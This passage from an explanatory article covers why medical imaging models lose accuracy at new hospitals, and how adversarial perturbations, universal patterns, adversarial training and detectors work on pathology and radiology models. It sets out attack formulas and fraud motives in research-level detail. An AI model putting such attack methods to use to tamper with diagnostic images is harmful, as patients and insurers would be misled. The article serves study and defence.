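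RADAR's developers designed it to avoid shortcuts. Zhang Jianpeng of DAMO Academy told 新智元 that a model which processes the whole abdomen at once easily takes shortcuts, and that important abnormalities get lost among the normal tissue. RADAR instead divides the scan into organs and learns to match each one with the part of the radiologist's report that describes it. Its average AUC was 0.913, compared with 0.776 for the best competing model of its type. This large advantage does not establish that matching organs to text removed any shortcuts, because it could have other causes, such as more or better training data.

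### Different patients and different labels

Accuracy can fall even if the scanner is identical and the model uses only real signs of disease. Suppose a model detects 95% of large bleeds in the brain and 60% of small ones. At a hospital where 80% of bleeds are large, its sensitivity is

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.88$$

At a hospital where only 40% of bleeds are large, the same calculation gives a sensitivity of 0.74. The model detects each kind of bleed as well as before, but the second hospital has a larger share of small bleeds, which are harder to detect. Sensitivity therefore depends on how severe the disease is among the patients, as well as on the model.

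A change in prevalence alone would not change sensitivity, but in practice prevalence and severity often change together. Specialist hospitals receive patients whom other doctors already suspect are ill, while screening programmes find more early disease.

The new hospital may also label the same image differently. In the breast-mass study, a single radiologist labelled the margins in the Duke training images. The labels for the external images came from Emory's and iCAD's own records, and iCAD recorded only whether a margin was spiculated (having thin lines that radiate from the mass). Radiologists may disagree about whether an edge is indistinct or well defined, and a model that has learned one radiologist's habits will be marked wrong when another's label differs.

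Moffett and colleagues' results allow a rough check of this explanation, because biopsies had established which masses were cancer, and a biopsy result does not depend on how a radiologist describes an edge. IAIA-BL's AUC for margins exceeded chance by 0.45 at Duke, and it lost 0.32 of that, or 71%, at Emory. The average fall in AUC for cancer was 0.12, only about 35% of the amount by which IAIA-BL's AUC for cancer exceeded chance at Duke.

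Disagreement over labels may have caused part of the fall, which would explain why the loss was smaller against biopsy results. The loss could also have been smaller because IAIA-BL needed less precise margin scores to separate cancers from harmless masses. If the loss against biopsy results is real, disagreement over labels cannot explain the whole fall, but the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure that it is.

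Label errors may also have made the haemorrhage model look worse in Delhi than it was. Peña Gutiérrez and Bustacara Medina counted a scan as positive if at least two of three radiologists had seen bleeding. A later project, BHX, marked where the bleeds were on individual slices of the same scans. It marked at least one bleed in 25 of the scans that a majority of the radiologists had called negative.

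Peña Gutiérrez and Bustacara Medina attribute such conflicts mainly to gaps in BHX's coverage. Gaps could explain why 31 positive scans have no marked slices, but not why 25 negative scans do. If all 25 contained real bleeds and the model had flagged every one, false alarms would fall from 57 in 275 scans to 32 in 250, and specificity would rise from 79% to 87%. These conflicts couldn't account for a larger rise, and 87% is still well below the internal 96%.

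### Can a study tell the causes apart?

The simplest comparison, between a model's internal and external scores, mixes the difficulty of the new images with the effect of moving the model. A better design trains one model at each hospital and tests both models at both hospitals. Ridley's *Accuracy of AI algorithms may drop with independent data* describes an older experiment of this kind, in which Ian Pan and colleagues trained networks to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. These are the AUCs for one type of network.

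| Training images | Tested on National Institutes of Health images | Tested on Rhode Island Hospital images |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 0.900 | 0.924 |
| Rhode Island Hospital | 0.855 | 0.960 |

The network trained on the National Institutes of Health images scored higher in Rhode Island than on its own test set, but it was still 0.036 below the local network, which reached 0.960 on the same Rhode Island images. Without that comparison, researchers might have concluded that the network lost nothing by moving.

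In the other direction, the Rhode Island network's AUC fell by 0.105, from 0.960 on Rhode Island images to 0.855 on National Institutes of Health (NIH) images. The NIH network, which had trained on the NIH collection, scored 0.900 on the same test images. About 0.060 of the fall is therefore due to a harder test set, and about 0.045 to the move. This split assumes that the two training sets were equally useful apart from their origin. If one was larger or more accurately labelled, its network would have an advantage unrelated to location.

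Pan's design separates the accuracy lost by moving a model to another hospital from the difficulty of the test, but it does not show whether the scanner, the patients or the labels caused the loss. The sites in the breast-mass study show why the cause is hard to determine.

| | Duke | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner manufacturer | GE 81%, Hologic 19% | Hologic 100% | GE 52%, Hologic 28%, Siemens 20% |
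| Patients aged 50 or under | 17% | 30% | 10% |
| Categories in the margin labels | Three | Three | Spiculated or not |
| IAIA-BL's margin AUC | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Emory differs from Duke in scanner manufacturer, patient age and who labelled the images, so any of these could have caused the loss of accuracy at Emory. The two universities had a similar racial mix, so race is an unlikely explanation. Comparing only GE machines at Duke and iCAD would hold the manufacturer constant, but not the patients or the labels. Comparing Hologic images from Duke and Emory would be even less useful, because the Duke test set has only 15 Hologic images.

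Researchers would have to image the same patients on both machines to isolate the scanner's effect. To isolate the effect of the labels, they could ask the same radiologists to read images from both hospitals without knowing where each image came from. They could account for differences between patients by comparing people of similar age and disease severity, although they can match only on characteristics that both hospitals have recorded.

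Without such a design, a plausible explanation can hold at one hospital but not at another. The simpler haemorrhage model scored each slice of a CT scan separately and used the highest score for the whole scan, so a scan with more slices had more chances to produce a false alarm. The internal test scans had about 35 slices each. In Delhi, where most scans used much thinner slices, the average was 218.

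The model wrongly flagged 71 of about 591 internal scans without bleeding, or 12%. If each slice had the same independent chance q of causing a false alarm, then

$$1-(1-q)^{34.5} = 0.12 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.0037 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 1-(1-q)^{218} \approx 0.55$$

The number of slices alone would thus raise the false-alarm rate from 12% to about 55%. The observed rate in Delhi was 61%, so slice thickness seems to explain nearly the whole increase, although neighbouring slices are similar and so not independent.

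But the scans from Iraq averaged only 37 slices, almost the same as the internal ones. By this calculation, the model should have raised false alarms on about 13% of the Iraqi scans without bleeding, but it flagged 25 of 39, or 64%. Something else must have raised the scores in Iraq, and the same thing may have happened in Delhi.

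## How do adversarial inputs make a medical imaging model fail?

In an adversarial attack, someone calculates which pixel changes would most increase a particular model's error, whereas a new scanner or a fold in the tissue changes the image in ways that don't depend on the model. Each of the attacker's changes can be too faint to see because there are thousands of them, and their effects on the model's output add up.

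### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest possible model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store is 1/255. To raise the score, an attacker adds 1/255 to every value with a positive weight and subtracts it from every value with a negative one. If the weights w_i have an average size of 0.001, the score rises by

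$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \frac{1}{255}\times 150{,}528\times 0.001 \approx 0.59$$

Suppose the score is the logarithm of the odds of disease. Raising it by 0.59 increases the probability of disease from 40% to 55%, which changes the diagnosis if the threshold is 50%. A change of 4/255 per value raises the score by 2.36, which increases the probability from 10% to 54%.

If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out. The score would typically move by √150,528 × 0.001/255, or about 0.0015, which is 388 times less than if every change pushed the score in the same direction.

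A neural network is not a weighted sum, but it behaves approximately like one when the changes are small enough. The gradient of the loss L gives the weights, because it measures how much the model's error grows as each pixel value rises. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a formula in 2014:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every value moves by exactly ε. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one, while keeping the total change within ε. The most common of these is projected gradient descent (PGD).

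### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate the gradient. An attacker without the parameters can still mount a black-box attack by designing the changes on a different model and relying on transfer, the tendency of changes that fool one model to fool others. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) warned in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that transfer could be easy in medicine because developers often adapt the same few public networks.

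Attacks also differ in how many images they work on. An attacker who calculates a change for one particular image must have that image in advance. A universal attack uses one fixed pattern that the attacker can add to any image.

### The first medical experiments

Finlayson and colleagues trained three classifiers on public data to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. Both white-box and black-box attacks succeeded against all three. In an example from their paper *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), the model was more than 99% confident that a mole was benign, but after an invisible change to the photograph, it was 100% confident that the mole was malignant.

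*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu et al., 2019) found that medical models can be more vulnerable than models for everyday photographs, and proposed two reasons. The first is that medical images are full of fine biological texture, which creates many areas where a small change has a large effect on the model's output. The second is that developers tend to use networks designed for much larger and more varied collections of photographs, and these networks can fit a small medical dataset in a way that makes their output very sensitive to small changes in the input.

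A model's vulnerability to attack also depends on its type of network. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) compared a transformer with ResNet, a convolutional network, which builds up its answer from small neighbouring areas of an image. Both learned to distinguish three types of kidney cancer using slides from 897 patients. The table gives their AUC on 249 patients from another hospital, under PGD attacks of increasing strength. The last two columns are for versions trained on attacked images, a defence called adversarial training.

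| Attack strength ε | ResNet | Transformer | ResNet, adversarially trained | Transformer, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.951 | 0.932 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.908 | 0.944 | 0.922 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.827 | 0.932 | 0.906 |

Without an attack, ResNet and the transformer had AUCs too similar to choose between them, and both had passed an external validation. At the highest attack strength in the table, ResNet did worse than chance. In a second task, classifying stomach cancers, its AUC fell from 0.782 to 0.000, meaning it ranked the cases in reverse order. Blur or noise that destroyed all the useful information would lower AUC only to 0.5, which is chance.

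If ε is on the usual scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0015 is less than half the smallest step that an 8-bit file can store, so saving the image would probably round it away. An attacker would then have to alter the pixel values after the software had opened the file.

The transformer resists very faint attacks better than ResNet, but a somewhat stronger attack nearly removes this advantage. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues call transformers "orders of magnitude more robust", but on the 450 image tiles for which they counted successful attacks, PGD fooled the transformer 3.5 to 6.5 times less often than ResNet at the strengths in the table. At a strength of 0.1, near the limit of what people can see, the success rates were 61% and 64%.

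### One pattern against many pathology models

A foundation model is a network that developers pretrain on a very large image collection and then adapt to many tasks. In pathology, it usually converts a patch of tissue into a list of numbers called features, which a small classifier uses to classify the tissue. If many hospitals build on the same few foundation models, an attack on one model could affect many products.

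Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, looked for a single pattern that would disrupt such models on any image. They started with 100,000 patches of colorectal tissue in nine classes, such as fat, muscle, mucus and tumour. Their algorithm repeatedly adjusted a pattern so as to minimise the cosine similarity between the features u of an original patch and the features v of the same patch with the pattern added:

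$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

This measure is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The algorithm never used the tissue labels, so it made the features useless for any diagnosis rather than pushing images towards a chosen wrong one. It also hid random parts of the pattern during the calculation and disabled parts of the model's attention mechanism, which kept the pattern from depending on quirks of one network. The calculation took about 13 minutes and needed only 900 images.

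They made the pattern using one foundation model, UNI2-h, and added it unchanged to test images from 50 other patients. The pattern lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on all seven foundation models in the main test, including the six not used to make it. It also worked on two convolutional pathology networks, KimiaNet and CSCO, and on images from other collections. The table lists the results for which the article gives exact figures before and after the pattern was added.

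| Network | Test images | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h, used to make the pattern | Colorectal tissue | 97.4 | 12.3 |
| Virchow2 | Colorectal tissue | 97.2 | 25.5 |
| Prov-GigaPath | Colorectal tissue | 96.4 | 48.7 |
| KimiaNet | LC25000, lung and colon tissue | 92.8 | 46.9 |
| KimiaNet | The Cancer Genome Atlas, six tumour types | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| CSCO | LC25000, lung and colon tissue | 83.1 | 20.0 |
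| CSCO | The Cancer Genome Atlas, six tumour types | 51.0 | 11.6 |

With nine classes, an accuracy of 12.3% is close to random guessing. Random noise within the same limit had almost no effect on any of the models, as expected from the linear example. A one-step attack using the gradient-sign formula was much weaker, leaving UNI2-h at 67.2% accuracy and Virchow2 at 70.5%.

The size of the loss on unfamiliar images is less certain. The preprint *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on images from The Cancer Genome Atlas fell by about 20% across all the models. The 2026 article gives a range of 16.1% to 51.6%, which is more informative because it shows that some models lost far more accuracy than others.

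Wang and colleagues also made patterns for single images and for single tissue classes. The next table gives UNI2-h's accuracy, which was 97.4% before any attack.

| Pattern designed for | Accuracy on the images used to design it (%) | Accuracy on new images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| One tissue class | 1.4 | 29.8 |
| Any image | 14.1 | 12.3 |

A pattern made for one image fooled the model every time on that image but was almost harmless on other images. The universal pattern was slightly less effective than the single-image pattern on the images used to design it, but it worked just as well on images the attacker had never had.

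The team offers two explanations for why the pattern transfers. The pattern contains small dark shapes that resemble cell nuclei, which all pathology models must learn to use. It also has a grid that lines up with the squares into which a transformer divides an image. The grid cannot be the whole explanation, because the pattern also fooled convolutional networks, which do not divide images this way.

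Each pixel could change by at most 20, presumably out of 255, or about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but the attack is about 50 times stronger than the strongest in the table from Ghaffari Laleh's team. A pattern of that size would remain after the image was saved in an ordinary file.

Most of the experiments measured errors on small patches, but a diagnosis depends on a whole slide. The team therefore also attacked SlideChat, a system that answers questions about whole slides, by adding a pattern to the patches of each slide. Its accuracy in identifying tumours with oestrogen receptors fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. Across all tasks, accuracy fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%, even though the team had designed the pattern on the same image encoder that SlideChat uses. The article presents the result as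 proof that combining patches does not smooth out the damage. The overall loss of five points suggests that combining them may smooth out much of it, although accuracy also had less room to fall from 54.2%.

### How often do attacks transfer?

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tried to measure transfer more systematically. They ran seven attacks at five strengths against four convolutional networks and three transformers, using pathology, skin, eye and chest images. They designed each attack on one network and tested it on others of the same type, in 3,500 combinations altogether.

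Attacks designed on one transformer succeeded 91% to 93% of the time on another. Among convolutional networks, the rate was 72% to 82%. The success rate hardly changed when the attacks became 16 times stronger, and it was almost uncorrelated with how much the images visibly changed. Curl and colleagues conclude that studies should report the size and visibility of an attack as well as its success rate.

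The recommendation is sensible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The networks had learned to classify everyday photographs, and the team applied them to medical images without further training. The team also counted an attack as successful whenever the network's answer was wrong afterwards, even if it had been wrong before. A network that guessed at random among nine tissue types would therefore show a success rate of 89% without an attack. This would explain why the strength of the attacks made so little difference. When Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used PGD to attack a ResNet that had learned the task, the success rate rose from 14% to 50% as the attack became six times stronger.

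The high transfer rates between transformers are unreliable for the same reason. The results from Wang's team are better evidence because their classifiers were accurate before the attack.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial changes can exploit patterns that help a model classify ordinary images correctly, as Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) show in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. Such changes could also exploit quirks of the network that have nothing to do with disease. The paper calls a feature "nonrobust" if it predicts the correct label but a tiny change to the image can make it point to a different class. The faint features in the theoretical example from Tsipras and colleagues are nonrobust in this sense.

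To isolate these features, the team took training images that a network had classified correctly and picked a new class at random for each one. They altered each image, changing no pixel by more than 4/255, until the network gave the new class, and then relabelled the image to match. A chest X-ray of a healthy child might still look healthy but now carry the label "pneumonia". A radiologist would see ordinary images with random labels, because only the nonrobust features matched the new labels.

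The team then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered ones with their correct labels. The new network did better than chance on all five datasets, which it would not have done if the tiny changes had been meaningless quirks of the first network. Its balanced accuracy was 59.2% on nine classes of colorectal tissue, where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on pneumonia, where chance is 50%.

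A model can therefore score better on an ordinary benchmark by using features that an attacker can easily reverse. The experiment also suggests that attacks transfer because separate networks trained on similar images can learn the same fragile features. It did not identify these features. Some may be real biological texture too fine for people to notice, and others may be traces of the scanner or the laboratory. All the networks were of one convolutional type, and the images were only 32 pixels wide, so the balance between the two kinds of feature could differ at the resolution pathologists use.

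### Attacks on segmentation

An attack on a segmentation model can use the same formula, with the loss added up over every pixel. In 2019, Utku Ozbulak and colleagues showed that an attacker can also choose the outline the model draws. They did this by making mostly invisible changes to skin photographs and images of the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

In 2018, Magdalini Paschali and colleagues used adversarial images to test networks that outline brain structures on MRI scans (segmentation) and networks that classify skin lesions. Networks with similar accuracy on ordinary test images differed widely in how much accuracy they lost on the adversarial ones, so a segmentation benchmark would not have identified the more robust networks.

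Neither experiment involved glands. Wang's team mentions segmentation and cell counting only as possible extensions of its work, so the universal pattern's effect on a model trained on GlaS is unknown. A test of this should use object-level scores, because the pixel-level Dice score would barely change if an attack made the model merge neighbouring glands.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training makes a model practise on attacked images. Mouton and colleagues used a loss function that Zhang, Yu and colleagues had proposed in their work on the trade-off between robustness and accuracy:

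$$\text{CE}\big(y, f(x)\big) + \beta\,\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta^*)\big)$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, penalises wrong answers on the original image x. In the second term, δ* is the most harmful change the algorithm can find within the limit, and KL measures how much the model's class probabilities differ between the original and the attacked image. The constant β, which was 5 in this study, sets the weight of the second term. Training takes about ten times as long as usual because the algorithm has to attack every image before learning from it.

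The table gives balanced accuracy for the two datasets where the paper reports the loss of accuracy in most detail. The corrupted images come from MedMNIST-C, the benchmark of simulated faults.

| Dataset and training | Ordinary images (%) | Corrupted images (%) | Attacked images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue, ordinary training | 88.6 | 24.9 | About 0 |
| Colorectal tissue, adversarial training | 76.1 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
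| Retinal scans, ordinary training | 82.9 | 27.7 | About 0 |
| Retinal scans, adversarial training | 72.6 | 60.9 | 59.0 |

On both datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by more than ten percentage points, and the drop ranged from 2 to 12 points across all five datasets. A developer who chose models by their benchmark score would therefore reject the more robust one. Adversarial training also improved accuracy on corrupted images, but the gain might have been smaller in a comparison with ordinary networks trained on blurred and noisy images. An accuracy of 57.5% under attack would still be far too low for clinical use.

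Adversarial training reduced performance on ordinary images much less in the kidney-cancer experiment, where AUC fell by only 0.006 for ResNet and 0.020 for the transformer. One likely reason is that those models were trained on changes of at most 0.0015, about a tenth of the limit that Mouton and colleagues used. The loss seems to depend on how large an attack the model must withstand, so a small loss may mean that the model is protected only against small changes.

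Adversarial training can also fail against a different kind of attack. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested AdvDrop, which removes fine detail from an image instead of adding noise. Training against PGD made both the ResNet and the transformer more vulnerable to AdvDrop at its highest setting. The attack's success rate rose from 56% to 76% of tiles for the ResNet and from 45% to 64% for the transformer.

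Wang's team tried a related defence on their foundation models. It adds inputs called robustness tokens, which the developer trains to keep a model's features stable under attack. With the tokens, UNI2-h's accuracy under the universal attack rose only from 12.3% to 14.4%, and Prov-GigaPath's fell from 48.7% to 10.0%.

### Detecting an attack

A hospital could try to detect altered images and send them to a person, rather than make the model robust. Detection can look easy in tests. Ma and colleagues found that simple detectors identified medical adversarial images with an AUC above 0.98. Wang's team trained a small network to recognise their own universal patterns, and it caught 99.7% of attacked patches while wrongly flagging 1.3% of clean ones.

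*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a detector that needs no training. It adds faint random noise to an image several times and measures how far the diagnostic model's output typically moves. The output usually moves very little on clean images, but on attacked images it tends to return towards the correct class. The detector flags an image if the change is more than twice the standard deviation measured on clean images.

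In tests on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, with three networks and four attacks, the detector on average caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. These figures exclude failed attacks and images that the model had misclassified before any attack. In one test that included all 624 chest X-rays, the detector caught 86.1%, though some of the images it missed were failed attacks that would have done no harm.

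Even a 3% false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. If one image in 10,000 were an attack, a hospital with 100,000 images a year would catch nine or ten attacks and investigate about 3,000 clean images.

In their conclusion, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also claim "the inability to craft an adaptive attack", meaning an attack designed by someone who knows about the detector. They argue that noise destroys the attacker's changes, but they report no attempt to build an attack that survives the noise. Finlayson's team had written in 2018 that adversarial examples are generally robust to random noise.

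The linear example shows why adding noise to an attacked image may not cancel the attack. The attacker's changes remain in the image, and in that model an attack of 0.01 per value moves the score by 1.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, three times as large, typically moves the score by only 0.012 because it has no consistent direction. That small shift is as likely to help the attacker as to hinder them.

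The detector may have worked partly because real networks are not linear. The test probably also made detection easier, because the attacks stopped as soon as the model's answer changed. This left many images just past the threshold, where a small disturbance can change the answer back. An attacker could continue past that point, or choose changes that work on average over many random samples of noise.

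Other defences have failed when attackers took them into account. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods in 2017. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, including a detector by Kevin Roth and colleagues that also added noise and measured how the model's scores changed. Wang's team found the same problem in pathology. Smoothing the images removed most of the effect of their original attack, but it also blurred detail that pathologists need. When the team designed a new pattern to account for the smoothing, accuracy fell sharply again on all seven foundation models.

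The claim that nobody can craft an adaptive attack is therefore unsupported and probably wrong. The detector may still be useful against attackers who do not know about it, and it may force other attackers to make larger changes to the image.

### Would anyone attack a medical model?

An attacker with access to hospital images has simpler options than making an adversarial image, such as swapping one patient's scan for another's or editing the report. A doctor who examines the adversarial image would see nothing wrong with it and could overrule the model.

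Finlayson and colleagues argue that the most likely attackers are people who submit images as part of their work. An American insurer might pay to remove a mole only if a melanoma model classifies it as suspicious, so a dishonest clinic could profit by altering photographs of harmless moles. The team notes that medical fraud already costs about $250 billion a year, and that some clinics routinely choose billing codes to get more money from insurers' software. Similarly, a company running a drug trial could alter the scans taken after treatment if a regulator relied on a model to measure the result. Some attackers might mean well, such as a doctor trying to get a patient a treatment that an algorithm would deny.

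In these cases the attacker already has the image, and there may be no doctor checking the model's answer. Swapping in another patient's scan is also risky, because retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, and an insurer could check whether a new image matches the patient's earlier ones. An adversarial change leaves those identifying features in place. Expert review may not settle borderline cases, because specialists disagree about the correct diagnosis.

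Outsiders can sometimes get access too. In 2019, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues intercepted and altered CT scans on a working hospital's network, in a covert test that the hospital had allowed. In a separate part of the study, they used a neural network to add and remove lung tumours, which misled three radiologists and a diagnostic model. This tampering is a broader threat than an adversarial attack because it changes what a doctor sees, but both need the same access.

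There is much less evidence of real attacks. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in March 2019 that sophisticated adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context", and the later experiments described here were all on research models. The absence of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack leaves an image that looks normal and a diagnosis that looks like an ordinary mistake. But that is no reason to think attacks are common, while faulty or unfamiliar images certainly reach hospitals every day. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson describes the aim as modest: to have such attacks acknowledged as one potential pitfall among several.

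The risk also depends on how a hospital or insurer uses a model, and is greatest where the person who supplies the image gains from a particular answer and nobody else examines the image. For such uses, Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the scanner or camera could calculate a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, when it takes the image. If software later changed even one pixel, the fingerprint would no longer match. Unlike a detector, this check does not require guessing what an attack looks like. It would not catch interference before the image is taken, such as holding the camera at an angle known to mislead the model.

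## Are foundation models more robust?

Some pathology foundation models are far less sensitive than others to which hospital supplied an image, but researchers have not found one that is unaffected. Pretraining on more slides tends to help, although one model trained on about 177,000 slides has outscored another trained on 3.1 million.

### From unlabelled tiles to a diagnosis

Developers of pathology foundation models cut slides into small square tiles and train a network on them without labels. In the widely used DINO method, software takes several random crops of a tile, varies their colour and orientation, and feeds them to two copies of the network. One copy, the student, learns to reproduce the output of the other, the teacher, whose parameters are a running average of the student's. A companion method, iBOT, hides parts of a crop and trains the student to predict the teacher's output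 for the hidden parts. Other developers match images with text, as RADAR's team did with CT scans and radiology reports.

Developers usually freeze the network after pretraining and use it to extract features, often 1,536 numbers per image tile. A research team then needs labelled images only to train a small classifier on those features.

*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* gives a reason to expect foundation models to be more robust. Their pretraining slides come from many laboratories and scanners, so their features should vary less with stain and scanner than those of a network trained on everyday photographs. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, explain why the features can still reveal which hospital a slide came from. Pretraining rewards a network for capturing any structure that recurs in the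 images, including a scanner's colours as well as tissue patterns. Two crops of one tile also share a stain and a scanner, so the student network can use both to predict the teacher's output. Random colour changes make colour less useful for this prediction but leave other clues, such as the sharpness of the scan.

### Neighbours from the same hospital

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PathoROB, a benchmark that measures how strongly a model's features depend on the hospital a slide came from. It covers 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 medical centres. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped to develop it, reports that a slide's hospital can be predicted from current models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. One classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch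 came from a hospital that had supplied mostly healthy tissue in training.

Features can reveal the hospital without causing such errors if the tissue itself has more influence on them. PathoROB's Robustness Index compares the two influences. For each tile, the software finds the k tiles with the most similar features, leaving out tiles from the same slide. It then counts the neighbours of the same class from another centre (SO) and those of another class from the same centre (OS), and adds up the counts over all tiles:

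$$\text{RI} = \frac{\sum SO}{\sum SO + \sum OS}$$

Suppose a tumour tile from hospital A has 11 nearest neighbours. Six are tumour tiles from A, three are tumour tiles from hospital B, one is a normal tile from A and one is a normal tile from B. The three tumour tiles from B count as SO and the normal tile from A counts as OS, so this tile alone would give an index of 3/4, or 0.75. The other seven neighbours do not count, because they match the tile in both tissue type and hospital or in neither. If a second tile has no SO neighbours and one OS neighbour, the index for the two tiles together is 3/5, or 0.6.

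What a score of 0.5 means depends on the dataset. With two classes and two hospitals in equal numbers, features unrelated to class or hospital would score about 0.5. With six classes and three hospitals, they would score about 2/(2 + 5), or 0.29, because there are five other classes but only two other hospitals. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) used an earlier version of the index in which scores could exceed 1, so its figures are not comparable with later ones.

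The table combines results from two company teams. *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Caris Life Sciences. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) describes Mascaret, a version of Midnight-12k that Waiv trained further to make it less sensitive to differences in scanner and stain. The Camelyon dataset contains lymph-node tissue with and without tumour, TCGA contains several cancer types, and Tolkach-ESCA contains six kinds of oesophageal tissue.

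| Model | Pretraining slides | Camelyon | TCGA | Tolkach-ESCA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mascaret | 12,000, plus further training | 0.907 | 0.893 | 0.972 | 0.924 |
| HERO | 575,000 | 0.836 | 0.884 | 0.956 | 0.892 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 177,000 | 0.862 | 0.838 | 0.959 | 0.886 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.806 | 0.822 | 0.955 | 0.861 |
| H-optimus-1 | 1 million | 0.645 | 0.853 | 0.944 | 0.814 |
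| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 0.478 | 0.858 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| UNI2-h | 350,000 | 0.544 | 0.803 | 0.923 | 0.757 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.399 | 0.738 | 0.754 | 0.630 |
| Phikon-v2 | 60,000 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.469 |

Phikon-v2's score of 0.019 on Camelyon means OS neighbours outnumbered SO neighbours by about 50 to 1. Much of this hospital signal may come from the scanner. When Filiot and colleagues plotted Phikon-v2's features for five Dutch centres, the three centres with the same scanner model formed a single cloud, and the other two, which had different scanners, each formed their own.

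*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness in the PathoROB study. In the table, however, Midnight-12k matches UNI2-h with about a thirtieth of the slides, and GenBio-PathFM beats Virchow2 with about a seventeenth. The models also differ in size, training method and the variety of their slides, so the correlation does not show what more slides alone would achieve.

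### A margin for every tile

Grisi and colleagues found that the Robustness Index is often calculated from a small part of the data. On Camelyon, the benchmark uses only 11 neighbours per tile, and for most tiles none of the 11 is of a kind that counts towards the score. Between 10% and 46% of tiles contribute to the score, depending on the model, so two models' scores can be based on different tiles.

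In July 2026 they proposed the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), which gives every tile a score. For tile i, the software searches outwards until it has found the five nearest SO tiles and the five nearest OS tiles, and compares their average distances:

$$\text{CRoMa}(i) = \frac{d^{OS}(i) - d^{SO}(i)}{d^{OS}(i) + d^{SO}(i)}$$

If the same tissue from another hospital is, on average, 0.2 away and different tissue from the same hospital is 0.3 away, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A negative margin means different tissue from the same hospital is closer than the same tissue from another hospital. The table gives results on Camelyon for some of the 20 pathology models and for DINOv2-B, a network pretrained only on everyday photographs.

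| Model | Robustness Index | Tiles that contribute to the index | Median margin | Tiles with a zero or negative margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.806 | 31.4% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 0.662 | 35.9% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.842 | 38.3% | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| UNI2-h | 0.515 | 13.0% | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 0.108 | 9.6% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 16.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% |
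| Hibou-L | 0.013 | 12.1% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 0.561 | 68.0% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

The margin and the index rank the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but the margin also shows how many tiles are vulnerable. Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median margin, but CONCH has nearly twice as many tiles with a margin of zero or below, meaning that the model places them no closer to their own tissue type than to their own hospital. GenBio-PathFM has the fewest such tiles, but they still make up about one in eleven. UNI scores very poorly on the index, but its median margin is close to zero.

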